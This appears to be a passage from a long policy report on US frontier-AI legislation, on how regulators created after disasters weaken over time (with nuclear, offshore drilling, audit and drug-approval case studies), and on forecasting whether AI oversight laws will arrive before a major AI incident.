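| Bills | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act (23 July); Stop Rogue AI Act, announced 9 September; Markey's investigation board (September); superintelligence ban (presented 23 September); ROOT CAUSE Act (18 November) |
| Enacted federal law | None |

The attack did not prompt everything in the table. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the AI Kill Switch Act to the attack, but the bill's sponsors presented it so soon after OpenAI's disclosure that they had probably started writing it earlier. The bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September did respond to the attack. According to WLRN, they cited the attack when they proposed that federal standards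 writers develop ways to find and control AI agents.

Members of Congress also went back to older bills, as Kingdon would predict. The Senate talks that LaCasse links to Jacob Coxon's resignation were about revising a bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced in November 2023. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old bill.

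The problem had attention and solutions were available, but political conditions prevented action. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, reported that consensus was elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. The House also had only that week left before it broke for the midterm elections. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reported that, after the elections, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, a request the companies could refuse.

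The 2026 incidents thus don't fit well with the claim that one shock produces a law, but they may be the first of several events that lead to one. Wiener's point about expectations suggests that break-ins by AI agents could instead become so common that each one shocks people less.

### Writing the emergency law first

If Congress tends to pass whatever is ready, advocates can prepare for a disaster by writing the law now. A university student proposed this for AI in an April 2026 column in The Progressive. The student wanted legislation "on the shelf" that would let the government shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis began, because Congress might otherwise debate for weeks, and complained that nobody had proposed a law for such a moment. The FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency suspension power, has since filled part of that gap.

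Similarly, US Treasury staff wrote a confidential plan for rescuing the banks, called "Break the Glass", in April 2008, before that year's financial crisis. Officials drew on it in September, when they asked Congress for $700 billion in a proposal about three pages long that would have barred courts from reviewing their decisions. The House voted down an expanded version, but Congress passed the rescue four days later. The final law included a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The early work gave legislators something to amend, but because the public had not seen the plan in April, the debate about safeguards took place during a panic.

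A public draft would allow that argument to happen earlier. It could settle which events trigger the emergency powers, who may use them, what evidence the developer must preserve and when the powers end. Balleisen advises policymakers facing a crisis to consider every available policy and to watch for measures that reduce one risk while raising another, which is also easier to do before the crisis starts.

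Companies can also have drafts ready before a disaster. Anthropic has written a federal bill, and OpenAI has published a plan under which the government could not block a release. If a disaster happened next year, Congress might adopt one of these because it was ready, and then consider the matter closed. The Los Angeles Times column describes how Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lobbied in 2022 for oversight by an underfunded agency instead of a stronger one. FTX collapsed that November, and the bill he had supported stalled, partly because of his support. Congress is therefore less likely to adopt a company's draft after a disaster that the company caused.

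Disasters create pressure to "do something" (Birkland 2009), and legislators who act in a hurry can get basic definitions wrong. In 1991, after several dog attacks in Britain, the House of Commons took a bill banning pit bull terriers through all its stages in one day. Courts then spent years deciding which dogs counted as pit bulls, and in 1997 Parliament gave judges back some discretion over whether a dog had to be killed. "Frontier model" is harder to define than "pit bull", and the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for structured testing already poses a similar problem of definition.

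Lawmakers acting in haste can also miss how much a rule will cost. Sarbanes-Oxley made companies assess their own financial controls, a requirement that Congress barely debated. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected this to cost an average company about $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. A 2005 survey of large companies put the first-year cost at around $3 million, also without auditors' fees. The surveyed companies were bigger than those in the estimate, but size is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

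Johnson's remark that AI legislation can't be rushed is reasonable, but it is a better argument for starting early than for waiting. The director of Irreplaceable, a group that began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress enough time to write a good law. But a pause would itself require a law or an agreement among the companies, which someone would have to draft first.

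An expiry date is a less burdensome safeguard for an emergency law, since Congress has to reconsider the law when people are calmer. But it also lets opponents end the law by doing nothing, as they did in September 2004, when Congress let a ten-year federal ban on assault weapons lapse.

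## How post-disaster regulators weaken over time

A regulator created after a disaster has to keep working long after most people have stopped thinking about the disaster. The law that created it often stays in force while its budget or staff shrinks or its rules weaken.

Public attention usually fades first. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts know about a problem but the public doesn't. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that the government can solve the problem. Next they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines, and finally another problem takes its place. Downs added that agencies created during the alarm usually outlast it and continue to have some effect.

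The industry stays interested because the rules affect its costs every year. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. Technology companies already have strong trade groups. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hardly any voter could follow that many bills. The association opposed a Connecticut bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it, so good organisation doesn't guarantee success.

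Budgets and appointments shift next. Few legislators lose votes by cutting the budget of an agency that most people have forgotten, and a new president can appoint leaders who share the industry's view of the agency. Those leaders can then reopen the rules, and companies supply much of the evidence for doing so because they know what compliance costs.

### Ageing, waves and capture

The political scientist Marver Bernstein compared this decline to ageing in his 1955 book on the commissions that regulate American business. In his account, reformers may struggle for 20 years or more to get a law passed. The young commission is energetic but inexperienced, and the companies it regulates have better lawyers. By maturity, it has lost most of its public supporters and avoids conflict with the industry. In old age, it mainly protects existing companies, until a scandal or emergency exposes this.

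John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, proposed a different pattern, the "regulatory sine curve", in a 2012 article on financial reform. Regulation intensifies after a crash, when political leaders can briefly organise the public, then relaxes as markets return to normal, until another crash restarts the cycle. In Coffee's theory, the strength of regulation depends mainly on the time since the last crisis, rather than on the agency's age as in Bernstein's.

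Neither pattern proves that an industry has captured a particular agency. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars make this accusation too easily. They wanted accusers to

- say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted to bring it about.

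A rule may also get weaker because voters chose a different government, or because the old rule was too strict.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975, has sometimes been too accommodating. In late 2001 its staff let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, which had an undiscovered hole in its lid, run for several more weeks before an inspection. The NRC's inspector general later found that staff had made the decision largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

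The changes of 2025 were bigger, and they came from the White House. On 18 February President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to his staff for review. On 23 May he ordered the NRC to

- decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and applications to keep old ones running within a year, with a cap on the hourly fees it could charge;
- finish a complete revision of its rules within 18 months;
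- reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer;
- reorganise and cut staff, in consultation with the administration's cost-cutting team.

On 13 June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029. The law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House did not accuse Hanson of any of them. By September about 200 employees had left the agency, which had fewer than 3,000.

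AI companies' demand for electricity helped to justify the changes. The May order named AI among the industries that nuclear power should supply. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a paper for the AI Now Institute, cite a forecast that generative AI will raise data centres' power demand by 160 percent by 2030. They also say that AI companies hope to get between five and fifty gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt, and developing one often takes ten to twenty years. Faster licensing could therefore do little to meet the 2028 target, but the target still adds to the pressure to license reactors faster.

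Some executives also have a personal stake. Sam Altman chaired the reactor start-up Oklo until April 2025, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on its board before he joined the government. The NRC rejected Oklo's licence application in 2022 because the company had not supplied enough information.

There is still a serious case for faster approvals. NuScale applied for approval of its small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the NRC did not complete the final rule until January 2023. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide, and delaying them can keep coal plants, whose pollution kills people every year, running for longer. Congress agreed with much of this, and in 2024 large majorities in both parties passed the ADVANCE Act, which lowered fees for advanced reactors and set a 25-month limit for some applications at existing sites. The NRC has also shown that it can work faster. In December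 2025 it finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 it had first expected.

Licensing is only part of the delay, though. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, it took much less time than construction. The radiation question is also less settled than the order implies. Below a certain dose, any extra cancers are too few for most studies to detect, so critics think strict limits waste money. But a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers found that cancer deaths rose roughly in proportion to dose, even at fairly low doses. Guerra and Khlaaf object that there is no well-tested alternative to the current approach.

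By Carpenter and Moss's criteria, the evidence of capture at the NRC is mixed. Reactor developers and AI companies lobbied for quicker decisions, but the public also has an interest in them, and many members of Congress with no link to the industry voted for them. Congress set the 25-month limit through ordinary legislation, for designs and sites the NRC already knew. The president's 18-month limit applies to any type of reactor, and he removed a commissioner who might have resisted it. If the NRC granted licences with important safety questions still open, that would be evidence that speed was making reviews worse, but it may take years to appear.

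### The offshore bureau and the well-control rule

After Deepwater Horizon, the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement started with strong political support. Its predecessor had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, and within three years the number of inspectors had grown by about half. But the industry paid more than the government, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2014 that the Interior Department struggled to hire and keep oil and gas specialists. In 2016 the GAO found that the bureau still relied on pre-disaster investigation and enforcement policies.

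The bureau's main rule came out in April 2016, six years after the blowout. It set standards for well design and for blowout preventers, the valve stacks meant to seal a well in an emergency. A year later President Trump ordered the Interior Department to reconsider it. The bureau's new director, Scott Angelle, had recently served on the board of a pipeline company. In December 2017 the bureau stopped a study it had commissioned from the National Academies on how to improve its inspections. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calculated in 2019 that inspections had fallen by 13 percent under Trump and enforcement actions by 38 percent. Inspectors could still find as many problems with fewer visits if they chose the riskiest platforms, as the bureau said it was starting to do.

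The revised rule of May 2019 left 274 of the original 342 provisions unchanged. One change let operators test some blowout preventers every 21 days instead of every 14. Another, more relevant to AI, let operators hire any qualified independent firm as a verifier. The 2016 rule would have required outside verifiers approved by the bureau, but the bureau never approved any. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could disappear in the same way, without a vote in Congress, if the Commerce Department was slow to license them and then asked for a simpler system.

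The bureau estimated that the revision would save companies about $1.5 billion over ten years. Deepwater Horizon cost BP about $65 billion. If another such disaster would cost as much, the revision was worth making only if it raised the ten-year chance of one by less than about 2.3 percentage points (1.5 ÷ 65). Nobody has measured the change in risk, so Carpenter and Moss's first condition is hard to satisfy here, although the oil industry's wish for a weaker rule is well documented.

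In August 2023 the Biden administration tightened parts of the rule again. The 2017 and 2021 changes of president explain the timing of the rule's changes better than Coffee's curve or Bernstein's theory does. No new blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon had prompted the tightening, which counts against Coffee's curve. Bernstein's theory doesn't fit because the bureau was only eight years old when it relaxed the rule.

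### The audit board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron, has had a similar history. Congress was the first to narrow the board's founding law. In 2010 it permanently exempted small public companies from having auditors check their financial controls, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years.

The board's members originally had two layers of protection from dismissal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss them only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president needed good cause to dismiss SEC commissioners too. In 2010 the Court ruled that this put the board too far from the president's control, and it struck down the board members' own protection. The SEC replaced the entire board in 2017. In June 2021, under President Biden, it dismissed the chairman and invited candidates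 for every seat. In July 2025, under President Trump, the chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee tried to abolish the board in 2025 by moving its work to the SEC. They argued that the two bodies duplicated each other's work and that the board was expensive, since its chair earned more than $600,000 a year. The House included the plan in a tax and spending bill that it passed by one vote on 22 May. In June the Senate's parliamentarian advised that the plan did not belong in a budget bill, which meant that it would need 60 votes instead of a simple majority. The Senate then dropped the plan, so the board was saved more by a procedural rule than by public concern about auditors.

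The board survived with less money and a lighter programme. In August 2025 it delayed its new quality-control standard for accounting firms by a year. The SEC approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million for the board, roughly 9 percent less than in 2025. The budget included large pay cuts for board members. The compulsory fee on public companies protects the board from Congress's yearly budget fights, but the SEC still decides how much the board may spend.

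Nobody can yet say whether audits have got worse, but the board's published inspection results will help to answer that. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. If the board stopped publishing such figures, outsiders would lose the easiest way to notice a decline.

### Why drug approval lasted

The requirement to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it has been law since 1962. It has survived complaints about delay, campaigns by patients and several presidents who disliked regulation. The main difference from offshore drilling is that a drug company cannot sell a drug until the regulator has reviewed its application, whereas an oil company can keep pumping when the offshore bureau lacks the staff to inspect its platform. Drug companies therefore have a reason to want a regulator with enough staff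 to do its job.

In 1992, drug companies agreed to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which they pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each application and the agency commits to review deadlines. The fees expire every five years, and Congress has renewed them every time because both the companies and the agency would lose if they lapsed.

Dependence on the industry's money has drawbacks. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, including more withdrawals. The FDA disputed some of their data. Still, deadlines may have changed how carefully reviewers worked, even though the legal standard for approval stayed the same. The law also did not protect the agency's staff from the 3,500 job cuts that the government announced in March 2025, though the government said the cuts would not include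 drug reviewers.

The NRC is also an approval agency, and its history shows the limits of this protection. Companies that need approval want the regulator to function, but also to approve things quickly. An AI regulator with a veto would probably have an adequate budget but face constant pressure over deadlines.

### Removal protection after Trump v. Slaughter

Reformers have usually tried to protect regulators by giving their leaders fixed terms and barring the president from dismissing them without cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed most of the second protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it overruled a 1935 precedent and ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to control anyone else who uses it. That power includes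 writing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The ruling directly concerned only one agency, but the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The NRC, which writes rules and issues licences, is very likely one of them. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's distinct history. A new AI commission would have no such history. ControlAI proposed its commission with staggered terms in 2025, before the ruling. Congress could still create it, but the terms would now only limit how long commissioners could serve, without protecting them from removal.

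The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress can probably still use. It can

- require the Senate to confirm more officials;
- set the procedures an agency must follow before it acts;
- require a minimum number of members for a decision, as it does for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB);
- require more than a simple majority, so that the president's party needs a vote from the other side.

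The last two could make an agency slow or unable to act, and a president can take advantage of that. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, in January.

The effect of empty seats on an AI regulator would depend on its powers. If developers needed its approval before releasing a model, they would press the president to fill the seats. If the regulator had to vote to suspend a model, a decision the FRONTIER Act would leave to the Commerce Secretary, developers would benefit from empty seats. A minimum-vote rule is therefore a good protection for an agency that approves models, but a poor one for the power to suspend them in an emergency.

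An investigator might keep more independence than a regulator, because a body that only publishes findings can more easily argue that it uses little executive power. The Supreme Court has not settled this question. The NTSB's separation from the Transportation Department does not depend on the answer, since Congress can still decide where to put an agency.

### Which AI proposals include the other safeguards

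| Safeguard | Existing example | AI proposals that include it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | NRC | ControlAI's commission | The president can probably dismiss members early |
| Fees from the industry | Audit board | Great American AI Act draft; New York's office; ControlAI's commission | Whoever controls spending can still cut it |
| Published findings on each company | Audit board, in part | OpenAI's June plan | The developer does the publishing |
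| Separate investigator | NTSB | Markey's board | Nobody has to follow its recommendations |
| A second enforcer | State securities regulators | Great American AI Act draft; FRONTIER Act | The federal case takes priority in the draft |

In a 2020 paper, the economist Matthew Johnson estimated that when the federal workplace safety agency issued a press release naming a company with serious violations, compliance at other workplaces nearby improved as much as it would have after 210 inspections. Publishing results this way costs a shrinking agency little, but its leaders can easily stop unless the law requires it.

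The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would make much less public. It exempts audit reports from public-records requests and has CAISI publish only combined findings, with redactions. Outsiders could not compare one company's results from year to year to see whether audits were becoming lenient. The draft also gives licensed verifiers immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so the fear of lawsuits would do little to keep verifiers careful.

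The draft is better on funding. Apart from the $300 million it authorises, it lets CAISI charge verifiers and large developers fees to cover its costs. The fees would go into a separate fund that CAISI could spend without a new vote in Congress. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and would set the fees. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office adds that CAISI could pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale. Higher pay would help with the offshore bureau's problem, though few governments can match what AI companies pay.

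A second enforcer is probably the most useful safeguard now that presidents have more control over federal agencies. After the dot-com crash, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated Wall Street analysts who had recommended shares they privately thought were bad. Federal regulators joined him, and in 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion. The Great American AI Act draft would let state attorneys general receive audit reports and sue for penalties. Their cases would have to wait if the US attorney general sued first over the same violation, and a lenient federal settlement might end them. The FRONTIER Act would also let states receive reports and enforce its penalties, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

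State laws offer a similar protection. The rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan outlined on 19 November would leave state laws in force where they are more protective than the federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If a later administration stopped enforcing the federal rules, California could still enforce its own, but someone would have to decide which state laws counted as more protective.

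### The three-year expiry date

The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The summary by Rep. Obernolte's office mentions an expiry date only for that override, but in the text, the sections that establish CAISI and require safety frameworks and audits also end after three years. The whistleblower protections have no expiry date. When the sponsors released the draft, they said that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but most of the draft's oversight would need another act of Congress to continue after the third year.

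Developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire verifiers, who would then audit them every six months. That would allow about four rounds of audits before the law expired, and Congress would have to start work on renewing it after two or three.

There are good arguments for expiry dates. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. Lawmakers who doubt a new rule may accept it for a trial period. The law professor Roberta Romano has argued that financial laws passed after a crisis should expire because they are made in haste. Expiry can also end a regulator that has come to protect its industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airlines' routes and fares from 1938, and in 40 years it let no new company join the major national airlines. In 1978 Congress set a date for its closure, and it shut at the end of 1984. Strict AI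 licensing could protect today's large developers from competitors in a similar way.

Coffee opposes expiry dates for financial reforms because they bring the law back to Congress after public attention has faded, when the industry has the advantage. Three years would be a short time for attention to AI to fade, and new incidents could keep the public interested. But if the rules worked and nothing went wrong, supporters would find it harder to justify renewing them.

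If the draft's main sections lapsed together, safety advocates would lose the audits, and developers would again face state laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois that the package would have overridden. As with drug fees, this gives the industry a reason to support renewal, though it could still try to renew the override without the audits. Trahan's rewrite would weaken the incentive because it would leave the stricter state rules in place, so developers would lose less if the law expired.

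Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected on 1 December that the override could stop states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). State laws would probably become enforceable again when the override ended, but by then states might have lost the staff who enforced them.

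Congress could also review a law regularly without letting it expire. The draft requires CAISI's director to report every year, starting in January 2028, on whether the definitions need updating and what legal powers the agency lacks. An act could keep that requirement, make the audits permanent and put an expiry date only on the computing threshold and the override of state laws. Congress would then have to revisit the parts most likely to go out of date, and the audits would continue even if it failed to agree.

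## Forecasting whether oversight comes before a major AI incident

Expiry dates matter only if Congress passes a law. People can forecast whether Congress will do so before frontier AI causes a disaster, but they have to define both events precisely enough that AI optimists and pessimists would agree afterwards on which came first.

### What would count as oversight

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, which closed at the end of 2025, is a good model for the legal half of such a forecast. A bill counted only if it became law, with the president's signature or over his veto, and contained binding requirements aimed specifically at AI. Executive orders, voluntary guidelines, research funding and bare definitions of AI did not count.

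A ban on using chatbots in job interviews would have met that test without letting anybody outside the companies examine a frontier model. A question about independent oversight needs a narrower event, and there are at least three candidates:

| Strength | What the law must do | Closest law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required audits | Oblige a frontier developer to have an outside body audit its safety practices | Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 |
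| Right of access | Let a government body examine records, staff or models without the developer's consent | EU AI Act; New York's new office may come close from 2027 |
| Power to block release | Let a government body stop or withdraw a model for safety reasons | EU AI Act, for the European market |

If audits are enough and any American law counts, oversight has already come first, because Illinois has enacted its audit requirement and no frontier model is known to have caused a catastrophe as the statutes define it. No American law has been written to let a government block a release, which a stricter definition of oversight would require.

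The outcome can also depend on whether a question uses the date a law is enacted or the date its duties take effect. If a disaster happened in 2027, a question about enactment would resolve as "oversight first" because of the Illinois law, although no auditor would yet have examined a model under it. A question about when the law's audit duty takes effect would resolve the other way.

The wording also has to exclude powers that governments already hold for other reasons. The export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models off the market without any frontier AI law. A usable federal question might be: "Before 1 January 2029, will Congress enact a statute, written to address the safety of frontier models, that requires at least one company training above 10²⁶ operations to undergo outside audits?" The questions for the other two strengths would differ only in their ending.

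### What would count as an incident

The statutes define a catastrophic risk, but a forecaster needs an event to predict. The obvious way to turn the definition into an event is to count any single incident in which a frontier model contributes, by one of the routes the statutes list, to harming more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Some likely disasters would still be hard to classify.

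In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world. A White House official later put the total damage at about $10 billion, but much of that was lost business and the cost of rebuilding computer systems. If an AI agent did the same thing, lawyers could argue for years about how much of the loss counted as property damage.

An AI-written error that shut down a power grid and killed 60 people might not qualify under the statutes, which roughly cover cyberattacks, weapons and escapes from human control.

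Proving a model's role in an incident could also take a long time. Investigators of a poisoning might recover the attacker's conversations with a model only three years later, or never. A sensible rule would rely on a published finding by a court or an official investigation, with a named panel to decide if neither exists after two years. It would use the date of the harm to settle which event came first. Forecasters would still miss some incidents that nobody traced to a model, which would bias the result towards "oversight first".

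### A model with two rates

Suppose that oversight arrives at a constant yearly rate *a* and a qualifying incident at a constant yearly rate *b*. At a rate of 0.2, the chance that an event happens in any short period is roughly 0.2 times the length of the period in years. Over a full year, the chance is 1 − e^−0.2, or about 18 percent.

The chance that neither event has happened by time *t* is e^−(a+b)t. Multiplying that by *a* × *dt* gives the chance that oversight then arrives first during the next brief interval *dt*. Adding up all the intervals between now and *T* years from now gives

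chance that oversight comes first = a/(a+b) × (1 − e^−(a+b)T)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the events happens within *T* years, and a/(a+b) is the share of those cases in which oversight comes first. The share in which the incident comes first is b/(a+b).

With *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.1 and *T* = 3, which are illustrative numbers and not estimates, e^−0.9 is about 0.41. Oversight comes first with a probability of 2/3 × 0.59, or about 40 percent, and the incident comes first with a probability of 1/3 × 0.59, or about 20 percent. The chance that neither happens within three years is about 41 percent, which makes it the most likely of the three outcomes, even though oversight is twice as likely as the incident to come first. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

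### Why the rates are neither independent nor constant

A disaster would probably make legislation much more likely, but that alone does not affect the calculation of which comes first, because the disaster has already happened. Factors that change the rates of both disasters and legislation beforehand do complicate it. Rapid progress in AI, for example, makes a disaster more likely and also alarms legislators. A smaller incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, may do the same. In one exercise, professional forecasters and subject experts estimated only a low chance of meaningful American action before 2027, but a higher one if an incident happened in the meantime.

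For example, suppose a fast world and a slow world are equally likely. In the fast one *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.18, and in the slow one *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.02. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, but over three years oversight comes first 36 percent of the time, the incident comes first 17 percent of the time, and neither happens 47 percent of the time. Someone who is unsure how fast AI is moving should therefore put more weight on neither happening than they would using the average rates.

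The rate for legislation, *a*, also depends on the political calendar, since a new president takes office in January 2029. If *a* were 0.1 in 2027 and 2028 and then 0.4 in 2029, its average would still be 0.2, but the chance that oversight comes first would fall to 38 percent and the chance that an incident comes first would rise to 22 percent.

Voluntary measures could make both a major AI incident and oversight legislation less likely. Good embedded evaluators, for example, might prevent a disaster and also persuade legislators that they don't need to act.

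### Forecasts of AI legislation

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough probability of that event. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* lists a contract from the American exchange Kalshi that was priced at 32 percent in March 2026. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* was at 30 percent in May.

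Neither price was a forecast of independent oversight, because a law that required only audits would not count in either market, while a ban on AI companions for children probably would. Kalshi's contract would pay out if a law banned the creation of products that use large language models, limited their training, barred them from certain uses or restricted their sale across borders. Polymarket has a similar list that also includes laws requiring human oversight of AI systems.

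Polymarket's price was also easy to move. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, a page that tracks the same market, showed a 9 percent chance in early June. Total trading had risen only from about $98,000 to about $99,000, so a few small bets were enough to cut the apparent chance of a law by two-thirds.

In October 2025, play-money traders in *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* estimated the chances of several kinds of law passing by 3 January 2027. They gave 43 percent to restrictions on deepfakes of real people, 29 percent to different rules for different classes of risk, and 13 percent to restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computing power. The odds were lower for laws closer to regulating frontier developers.

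Experts have also forecast government action that need not involve a statute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June, in which its expert panel forecast when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. If those dates mean the start of each year, all three answers imply a rate of about 0.19 a year, which happens to be close to the illustrative *a*.

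Two days after the survey closed, the government suspended foreigners' access to the two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided this did not count, because the company had already released them. That was a fair reading of the question, but a forecaster who predicted the government's action almost exactly would have received no credit.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters correctly expected no federal law regulating AI in 2025, though some took longer to reach that view. Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* traded at 25 cents earlier in the year. By December the price had fallen to 1 cent, according to Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May, but it did not trigger a payout because it punishes people for publishing intimate fakes and does not regulate the creation or use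 of language models.

Crowds of volunteer forecasters started with lower estimates. Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* stood at 5 percent in January 2025, with only four forecasters. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* indicates that its crowd's estimate fell from about 4 percent in May to 1 percent in December. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) put the chance of a moratorium on state AI rules in that year's budget bill at 3 percent. That forecast is impressive only if it was made before 1 July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

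A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so lower scores are better. The early Kalshi price scores 0.0625 and Metaculus's 5 percent scores 0.0025. But every one of these questions resolved "no", so always answering zero would have beaten all the forecasts. The record shows that forecasters can recognise when Congress is not about to act, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would notice if it were.

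Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, made the opposite mistake in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023). He bet $800 against $400 that Congress would pass a major AI law by 10 January 2025, which makes sense only if he thought the chance was above two in three. Congress passed no law on frontier models by then, though the bet also covered other areas, such as privacy.

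Hammond's argument has held up better than the date he forecast. He thought the chance of a law in any given year was a bad guide because Congress mostly does nothing and occasionally does a great deal at once. For example, Congress passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, which no forecast based on its usual pace would have predicted.

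### Forecasts of AI disasters

Forecasts of harm vary much more than forecasts of laws. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a single threshold of harm, and its experts also gave odds for a global catastrophe. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* set a lower threshold for damage, and a companion question set a higher one. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of experts rated 24 kinds of risk.

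| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, mid-2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | 62% (superforecasters 70%, public 35%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
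| Metaculus, January 2025 | AI malfunction with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, before 2032 | 75% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | The same | 80% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, before 2032 | 40% |
| MIT panel | Catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions, for each of 24 risks | Over 10% for 18 of them |

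MIT's experts could count "civilization-scale intangible harms", such as the collapse of democratic norms, as catastrophic. Their figures are therefore of little use for a statute that defines catastrophe by deaths and property damage.

The institute's experts also said that, if the smaller event happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying 62 percent by a quarter gives about a 16 percent chance by 2031, or a yearly rate of roughly 0.03. Multiplying medians is crude, but good enough here. Metaculus's 80 percent implies a yearly rate of about 0.26.

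Wording explains some of this gap. Metaculus asks about $1 billion of any economic damage, while the institute's question requires $100 billion unless people die. But Metaculus forecasters also gave a 40 percent chance to an event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, and both of those thresholds are higher than the institute's. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about how likely a disaster is, unless the few forecasters who answered that Metaculus question were careless.

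Neither matches the statutory threshold. The institute's forecasters most often expected the harm from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The statutes exclude lawful federal activity and most accidental errors, but they count serious injuries, and their damage threshold is a hundredth of the institute's.

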